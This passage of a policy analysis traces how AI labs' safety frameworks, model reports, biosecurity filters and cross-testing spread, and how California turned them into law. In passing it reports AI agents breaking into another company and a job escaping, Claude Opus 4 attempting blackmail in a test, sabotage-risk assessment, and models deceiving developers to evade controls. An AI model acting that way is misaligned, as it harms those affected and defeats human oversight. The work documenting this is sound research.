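Ordinary self-interest could explain much of the August pause, even without OpenAI's safety-minded founding. The agents had broken into another company and read OpenAI's own secrets. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, and the Senate opened an investigation. A firm with no interest in long-term AI risk would also have had good reason to stop and repair its security. In terms of the earlier payoff table, the company itself gained from much of this safety work, so it gave up less by pausing than it would have by delaying a model solely to protect the public.

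Some of OpenAI's actions went beyond urgent repairs. It held back its largest run to gather evidence about the model's behavior, and in September it stopped far more work than the single job that had escaped. This suggests that its safety-minded founding had some influence, though legal and political pressure was still high. The best comparison would be a lab without such a founding that caused an equally serious breach, but 杨 reports that OpenAI had the largest number of concerning incidents, and no close match is available.

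OpenAI's business kept growing despite the pauses. On September 29, during the second pause, the company launched a new personal assistant and other products. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Altman postponed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions." Meanwhile, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

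OpenAI's finances and governance therefore fit absorption better than norm-raising. Its founding as a safety-minded non-profit probably had some effect on how it responded once its models had caused harm, but did not lead it to act on the earlier warnings. If OpenAI paused before any breach and gave up a major release to do so, that would be much stronger evidence that its original priorities still constrain the business.

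## Anthropic's scaling policy and the frameworks other labs wrote after it

The group that left OpenAI in late 2020 started Anthropic, another company that trains large models, rather than founding a research institute or campaigning from outside the industry. They explained why in *Core views on AI safety* (2023).

### Why a safety-focused developer would build frontier models

They argue first that safety research requires advanced models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written set of principles. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will also need large models to prove it.

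This is a better argument for having access to frontier models than for building them. Anthropic (2023) reported that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that trained no frontier models, helped test whether a model similar to Claude 2 could operate on its own. But outside researchers need a lab's permission to run such tests, and they can't change how the lab trains the model.

Anthropic also wanted to influence its competitors. It hoped that policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or the basis for laws. Companies can dismiss a research institute's advice because the institute has no customers to lose, but they can hardly call a safeguard impractical while a successful rival is using it. Anthropic (2026) describes the result it wanted as a race to the top, in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them.

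The least certain part of the argument is whether rivals would respond this way. In the hypothetical market described earlier, a pioneer's example alone led rivals to adopt a cheap measure but not a costly delay.

### Whether Anthropic's founders sped up the race

Critics object that Anthropic's founders helped create the race they wanted to make safer. In 2019, while still at OpenAI, several of them worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its size, data and computing power increase. They published the laws in January 2020. The same team led the training of GPT-3, which was ten times as large as any earlier language model of its kind.

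According to the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 history of OpenAI, Dario Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but delay their release to allow time to make them safe. DeepMind soon responded to GPT-3 by putting more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers to do the same. Anthropic's chatbot project later reportedly led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner.

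Anthropic accepts that safety research could speed up dangerous technology and calls this a difficult trade-off, because careful labs that hold back too much end up studying outdated systems. It also expected rapid progress whatever it did, since spending on computing was growing quickly and could grow much further. It says it generally does not publish research that makes models more capable. It had a version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only when other companies' public models had nearly caught up.

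In Hao's account, executives at Google and Meta mostly resisted large investments in language models until ChatGPT alarmed them. This suggests that rapid scaling was less inevitable than Anthropic's founders believed, but also that GPT-3 alone did not start the race. The founders probably made the race start earlier, though nobody can say with confidence how much earlier.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is good evidence of restraint, because the company gave up a chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. But the delay did not make OpenAI wait, and Anthropic had no public rule that another lab could have copied. In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to write one.

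### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company, on September 19, 2023. Anthropic limited it to catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs.

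| Level | Dangerous capabilities | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, as with a chess program | None |
| 2 | Early signs, such as weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Basic security, training to refuse harmful requests |
| 3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs that the model can copy itself and act alone | Security that criminals are unlikely to defeat, and testing in which experts fail to get dangerous help |
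| 4 | Left for later | Left for later |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2 and promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model.

Anthropic's policy set separate requirements for training and use. The company had to have level 3 security in place before it trained a level 3 model, because thieves could steal the model even if the company never released it. It also had to have protections against misuse ready before anyone, including its own staff, used the model.

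Staff had to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning while a model would still need about six times its effective compute to develop those capabilities. Suppose the warning point is 100 units of effective compute and the danger begins at about 600. If staff find nothing at 99 units, they test the model again at 396, when it has passed the warning point but is still well below 600.

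Anthropic promised to pause training if a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready. It could resume once it had the safeguards, or if it found the test too cautious and replaced it through a formal process. If a model had already become too dangerous, staff had to lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

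The sixfold margin is based on the assumption that abilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no fixed margin, because Anthropic judged the science of testing too immature to set one. That revision also allowed six months between some tests instead of three, since frequent testing had left staff too little time to improve their methods. Early signs that a model could copy itself would now lead to further study, without automatically requiring level 3 safeguards. But Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that could automate AI research, and required written reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards.

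In May 2025 Anthropic activated level 3 safeguards for the first time, because it could no longer make a strong case that its newest model posed little risk of helping people make weapons. The safeguards included filters that check both users' requests and the model's answers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) credits the scaling policy with making the models much harder to trick into helping with weapons. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment made it harder to postpone. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of scaling policies before joining Anthropic in January 2025, so he is partly judging his own work.

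He considers the effect on security more mixed. Some staff thought level 3 required stopping even Anthropic's own skilled engineers from stealing a model, while others thought it required something easier. He also worries that the focus on model theft drew attention away from ordinary security improvements.

Anthropic says it met the level 3 standard at a reasonable cost, so it did not have to choose between keeping its promise to pause and putting out a major release. The higher levels would have been much more expensive. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, before it reached those levels.

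### Who followed, and when

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. The pause commitment had spread, on paper, to companies that had never described themselves as safety-focused.

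| Framework published | Company | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Evaluators published their own proposal a week later |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Britain had hosted the first summit a month earlier |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | The Seoul summit opened a few days later |
| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver | Both companies were preparing for the Paris deadline |
| By March 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42 | The Paris deadline was in February |

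That makes twelve companies, and Williams and Freund still counted twelve in March 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Several frameworks changed after publication. xAI, for example, published a draft in February 2025 and replaced it that August.

Eight of the twenty signatories had not produced a comparable framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none, including the French company Mistral, the Chinese companies Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI, and Inflection, which had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit. The other two were IBM, which had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

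Anthropic wrote in 2026 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI did, but Google DeepMind took eight months and published its framework just before a summit where governments were going to ask for one.

### Imitation and other causes

Anthropic was the first company to adopt a scaling policy, but it did not invent the idea. At the British summit in November 2023, Amodei credited the Alignment Research Center with first suggesting it (*Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The center's testing team, ARC Evals, later became the independent non-profit METR.

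METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes that a lab name the capabilities it could not yet handle safely, the protections it would need and the tests it would run. The lab would also say how it would respond to a warning and how outsiders could check that it had kept its commitments. METR thought this could appeal both to people who wanted to halt AI development and to those who thought it was too early to worry, since a lab would pause only if tests found a danger. METR did not expect voluntary policies to be enough and said they should not replace regulation.

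METR had discussed the idea with several organizations, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have taken it from METR directly. Anthropic turned the idea into a detailed policy that a company was willing to sign. Amodei spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the policy for three months, wrote several drafts from scratch and devised the safety levels. One of his co-founders spent half of their time on it.

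The people involved also knew one another well. METR credits much of its thinking to Paul Christiano, who led safety research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center. He was one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic agreed to consult before changing its policy. Because a small group of people moved between these organizations, several labs might have arrived at similar policies even if Anthropic had not published first.

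Governments also influenced these policies. Before its summit, the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies and recommended what it called responsible capability scaling. Anthropic welcomed the recommendation in its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and said it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. In late October 2023, OpenAI announced that it was writing one. This was five weeks after Anthropic's policy appeared and days before the summit, so either Anthropic or the government could have influenced OpenAI's decision.

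The text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives better evidence of copying. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is close to Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy. In another, it says Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. So ideas also spread from a company that was not founded with a focus on safety.

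The order of adoption helps separate the effect of Anthropic's example from the effect of the summits. In the eight months between Anthropic's policy and the Seoul summit, two companies published frameworks, and both had close personal ties to the group that developed the idea. Nine more followed in the ten months after the summit began. Anthropic's policy had been public since September 2023, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their own only after promising governments that they would.

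Anthropic's example seems to have mattered most as a model for governments and other companies. Williams and Freund write that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The Seoul commitments probably account for most of the frameworks' spread, since a company that had signed in public would have been embarrassed to miss the deadline. Several governments have since passed laws that build on the frameworks.

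### What the frameworks commit companies to do

OpenAI's framework resembles Anthropic's in basic design. The 2025 version sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. For self-improvement, Critical could mean AI that makes a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

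OpenAI also narrowed the framework in 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion risks such as political manipulation, saying that they did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle them through its other policies. It moved nuclear and radiological risks into a research category with lighter requirements, arguing that building a nuclear weapon requires materials and secret expertise that a chatbot cannot supply.

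Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

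A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Anthropic could therefore have gained 20 points by adopting commitments its competitors had already made.

| Area | Median company | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks through safeguards | 21% | 54% |
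| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis of risks and setting of limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest in governance, where copying should be easiest because a company can appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors without a scientific breakthrough. But only Anthropic described a senior risk position in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These measures cost little compared with delaying a model, although they could make it harder for a chief executive to overrule safety staff.

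Other gaps were common to nearly all the frameworks:

- Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified.
- Every company scored below 25 percent on saying how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without defining them.
- For AI that escapes human control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and often did not say who had the final decision. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why. A reader could rarely tell in advance what a company would do, or judge afterward whether it had kept its commitments.

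Low scores are not surprising in a field this young. The study scores written commitments, and a company might do more or less than it promises. The scoring involves judgment, and the criteria come from an earlier paper led by one of the study's co-authors. A different rubric would give different percentages. Still, the wide gap between the typical framework and the best available commitments suggests that the format had spread much further than the demanding commitments.

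### Exceptions for careless rivals

A lab that pauses alone could lose business to a less careful competitor without making the public much safer. Most early proposals therefore included an exception for this case. Anthropic's was narrow at first, and in 2023 the company explicitly rejected the idea that a rival's dangerous model would make its own model acceptable. Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, and OpenAI added a similar one six months later.

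| Text | When a lab may relax its safeguards | What the lab must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR, September 2023 | Rivals' work is unacceptably dangerous and the lab has exhausted other remedies | Say openly that its own work is no longer safe, and keep pressing for limits on every lab |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency," such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and explain the decision publicly as far as possible |
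| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI has confirmed that another developer built or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer |

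Anthropic's original exception applied to something like a wartime emergency, while the 2024 version covers ordinary competition, which is much more likely. The new exception is closer to what METR had suggested from the start, but METR wanted a lab to exhaust other remedies before going ahead. Anthropic promised only to make the case for regulation if it lowered its safeguards. The change was easy to miss because Anthropic put the new exception in a footnote and did not list it among the notable changes at the end of the document.

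OpenAI's version is stricter in some respects. The other developer must already have acted, while Anthropic could respond to one that was about to act. OpenAI must also share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the other company's.

There is a reasonable case for such exceptions. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, another company's safeguard against giving that help prevents less harm. A careful lab that loses its customers may also have less influence over the next generation of models.

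But these exceptions let the least careful developer affect everyone else's standards. Suppose two labs have safeguards that rate 80 out of 100, and a third releases an equally capable model with safeguards that rate 20. Under OpenAI's rule, a lab could in principle lower its safeguards to 21 and still have stronger ones than the third lab. OpenAI's promise not to raise the overall risk meaningfully would limit this, but each lab could argue that it was adding only a little to an existing danger. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

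## Which safety practices rival labs took up

Some safety practices are easier to trace than frameworks, because they are visible whenever a lab releases a model.

| Practice | Earliest users | Later adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety report with a new model | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic and Meta, July 2023; Google, December 2023; xAI, August 2025 |
| Training models on written principles | DeepMind, September 2022; Anthropic, December 2022 | OpenAI, 2024 |
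| Special safeguards against help with biological weapons | OpenAI, April 2025; Anthropic, May 2025 | Google and xAI, August 2025; Meta, by mid-2026 |
| Testing a rival's models | OpenAI and Anthropic, summer 2025 | None known by September 2026 |

Anthropic adopted all four early, but it was not clearly ahead of everyone else on any of them.

### Safety reports for new models

In January 2019, researchers, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a "model card" with each AI model, explaining what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. OpenAI took the idea further in March 2023 with a "system card" for GPT-4. The card was about 60 pages long and included dangerous answers that testers had gotten from an early version of the model. Anthropic published a model card for Claude 2 that July, and in 2025 it began calling its reports system cards,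 as OpenAI did.

Governments also asked for these reports. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies promised the White House that they would report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks.

Writing a report takes little work compared with testing the model, and customers want to know what a model does well and badly. But a frank report can embarrass the company that publishes it. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario. The headlines were about Claude, although Anthropic soon found similar behavior in other companies' models.

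The leading labs' reports now describe their tests in more similar ways. A test can underestimate a model that gets only one attempt or lacks the software tools an attacker would use. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, a single attempt will usually miss the danger, but 12 independent attempts have about a 72 percent chance of at least one success.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared developers' reports on dangerous capability tests in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI described giving their models tools and repeated attempts, while Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned neither. By the time of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google and Meta were also describing the tools they gave their models in cybersecurity tests.

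Anthropic tried a broader kind of report in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible." Anthropic released the report with an independent review by METR.

### Late, thin and missing reports

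Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, but did not publish its model card until April 16. The company explained that the first release was experimental, though the public was already using it. The six-page card contained little about dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google later published a separate report on the dangerous capabilities of Gemini 3 Pro. In 2026 the index's reviewers still placed Google slightly behind OpenAI and Anthropic on the detail of its model cards.

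OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 without one that July. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized xAI publicly, and the company published a model card six weeks after the launch.

The criticism may have helped, but xAI's reports remained thin. Its model card for Grok 4.1 in November gave results from some biology, chemistry and cybersecurity tests but didn't assign the model a risk level. It had no data on whether the model could automate AI research. The Future of Life Institute found even less from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which released their latest models without mentioning any tests for biological or chemical risks.

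OpenAI, which did much to establish these reports, faced a similar complaint in September 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog called the Midas Project accused the company of releasing its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. Google and xAI had mainly risked bad publicity in 2025, but by 2026 California law required large developers to publish summaries of such assessments.

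### Training on written principles

In September 2022, DeepMind presented an experimental chatbot called Sparrow, which had 23 written rules, such as not pretending to be human. People tried to make it break a rule, and DeepMind used their judgments of whether it had to train it. Three months later, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which the model does much of the judging itself. When Anthropic published its principles for Claude in May 2023, it credited Sparrow's rules as the inspiration for one group of them. This is unusually direct evidence that DeepMind influenced Anthropic.

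OpenAI published a comparable document, the Model Spec, in May 2024. That December it described training its reasoning models to consult the text of its safety rules before answering. OpenAI had long given written guidelines to the people who rated its models' answers, so it may have adopted these practices without copying Anthropic.

The method also makes a better product. Anthropic's version replaced much of the human rating of harmful answers and produced a model less evasive about sensitive questions. OpenAI reported that its method reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals.

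Publishing the principles has less commercial value, and it gives critics a standard to hold the company to. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. Others may train their models on unpublished written rules.

### Safeguards against help with biological weapons

Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but skilled users can often get around this training. In 2025, several labs added separate systems to catch requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI put one on its o3 and o4-mini models in April. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May. OpenAI applied a fuller set of protections to its ChatGPT agent in July, and Google and xAI reported their own safeguards in August.

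These systems test a lab's commitment more than reports do, because they cost money and do little for ordinary customers. An early version of Anthropic's filters increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24 percent and made the model refuse an additional 0.38 percent of users' requests. On a service handling ten million requests a day, that would mean 38,000 more refusals, some of them to biologists doing legitimate work. The lab's main benefit is protection from blame if someone tries to make a weapon.

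Four companies adopted such safeguards in about five months. Their models were becoming skilled at biology at roughly the same time, and all four had published frameworks that addressed the danger. Imitation can't easily explain the timing, because the safeguards take months to build. Anthropic's earlier policy, which helped shape the frameworks, probably influenced its rivals more than its filters did.

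Meta later added protections to Muse Spark because its tests showed that, without safeguards, the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers. Meta judged that the protections would reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The labs still disagree about which models need strong protection. Anthropic and OpenAI applied it to the models that the 2026 index examined, while Google judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached even its warning threshold. Differences between the models may explain part of this disagreement.

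Controlled trials have become less common. These demanding tests compare how well people plan an attack with and without a model's help. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A year later, the Future of Life Institute reported that no company had run such a trial for the flagship models in its index, though Google cited early results from an outside laboratory.

### Labs testing each other's models

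In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results together in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, and both labs relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests (OpenAI, 2025).

Claude was slightly better than OpenAI's best model at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. It did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini when testers tried to trick it into breaking its safety training. It declined to answer up to 70 percent of difficult factual questions, while the OpenAI models answered more often and made more things up. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* cautions that the two labs' reports are not directly comparable because each lab used its own methods.

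OpenAI found the tests "overall straightforward to run." Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said this kind of collaboration was increasingly important, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

The two companies nearly repeated the exercise in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Under the proposed terms described in 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would have been legally binding, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. It would have covered models already on sale, but not unreleased ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that they dropped the deal for unknown reasons.

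Ehsan suspects legal risk was an obstacle. If a rival warns in writing that a model is dangerous and the company sells it anyway, the warning could become evidence in a lawsuit. Ehsan also suggests that a rival could use its access to train a cheaper imitation. This explanation is weaker, because paying customers could already query the same models.

Cross-testing may therefore have drawbacks beyond the staff time it takes. The benefit to OpenAI was also modest, since it found that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched problems it was already working on.

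Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has called for rival labs to review one another's models before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, July 2026), and he was still promoting the plan in September (Abdullahi, *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan*, 2026). The plan would go further than the 2025 exercise, which came too late to affect whether either company released the models. OpenAI also said in September that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

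Labs have been more willing to use independent testers, who pose less of a competitive threat. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. OpenAI offers to pay these groups whatever they find, but it reviews and approves their publications. Organic certifiers have a similar conflict of interest because they depend on fees from the farms they inspect. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that its outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

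### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

By July 2024, 16 companies had signed the voluntary commitments that the White House first announced a year earlier. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the question asked by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and the full team settled the rest.

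| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

OpenAI and Anthropic scored highest, with Google and Microsoft close behind. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started in July 2023. Inflection, which had also presented itself as having a public purpose, scored less than half as much as OpenAI. A company's resources and its contact with other large labs may therefore matter more than its founding aims.

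All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Companies hadn't promised to publish evidence for most of them, and some companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. Apple had less than six months between signing and the cutoff. The study also didn't score companies before they signed, so it can't show how much the commitments changed their behavior.

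### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index about twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators in six areas, with a cutoff of June 3. It also sent each company a survey, and five replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

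| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |

Anthropic scored a C+ in 2026 and Google scored a C. The index gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. Meta received a D+, and the bottom three companies failed.

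Anthropic led in five of the six areas: current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it tested for a wider range of dangers and worked with more varied outside testers. Some leads were small. All three top labs received a C+ for risk assessment, and Anthropic and OpenAI both a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

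Every company in both summer editions except xAI moved closer to Anthropic's score over the year. OpenAI's gap fell from 0.54 points to 0.38 and Google's from 0.88 to 0.65, while xAI's grew from 1.41 to 2.01. Anthropic's own score hardly changed, so the gaps that narrowed did so because the other companies improved. Most of that progress came in the first half of the year. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, Meta's grade rose, but the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell.

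Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework and testing its models more thoroughly. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. It did not answer the survey, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors.

These grades are informed opinions rather than measurements. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every area. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The institute relied mostly on public information and could not check the companies' claims. Its 2026 edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which could have changed a company's score even if its conduct stayed the same.

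The institute's campaigning also affects what it measures. Its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organized, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A company could reasonably refuse to sign and still test its models carefully.

One reviewer worried that companies were safety-washing by promoting their products as safer than others when they differed only marginally on the largest risks. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, so a lab could match Anthropic there and still have a plan the reviewers considered inadequate.

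## What happened when lab frameworks became law

California legislators began writing rules for frontier labs in February 2024, when only Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks. Their first bill, SB 1047, passed that summer, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which California adopted as law a year later.

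### The changes Anthropic wanted in SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut its model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Early versions would also have created a new state agency and let the attorney general sue a careless developer before its model had harmed anyone.

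Anthropic objected to those last two provisions. In a July 2024 letter, it asked legislators to drop the agency and let companies choose their own precautions. Under its proposal, a company would be liable if a catastrophe happened, and a court would consider how good its safety plan had been. Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, accepted several of these requests. He removed the agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. In August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

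OpenAI opposed even the revised bill, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Google and Meta also objected. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported the bill, so a lab's position did not simply follow from how much safety work it did. Newsom vetoed it, writing that it singled out expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

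Anthropic's requests weakened the bill. Liability after the fact is a poor deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A lab worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion in damage would pay at most a tenth of the cost.

Amodei explains why Anthropic waited in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew how best to test for the dangers, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. He wanted companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results first, so that legislators would have the evidence to write stricter rules later.

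### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 largely follows that approach. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

The law applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 computing operations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* requires these companies to:

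- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, for which a system card is enough
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally
- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report problems, and not retaliate against them

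SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law therefore covers much smaller disasters than Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, which focused on those with thousands of victims.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards and outside testing, but the company sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards. The company can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not require any company to pause.

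A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company that must have a framework. In the hypothetical market described earlier, a fine below $220 million did not change whether a lab waited. A company may publish its reports on time to avoid California's fine, but it is unlikely to delay a profitable model for that reason.

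The reporting rule also has a large gap. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, so OpenAI would not have had to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face on that ground. It would have had to report one if the model had deceived the company to get around its controls and had made a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happened in a test meant to provoke such deception.

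Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the final vote. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the US government. The final law has a similar provision only for incident reports, where the state may accept an equivalent federal rule. Meta set up a political fund in California that summer to support candidates who favored lighter AI regulation, but it later called SB 53 a positive step.

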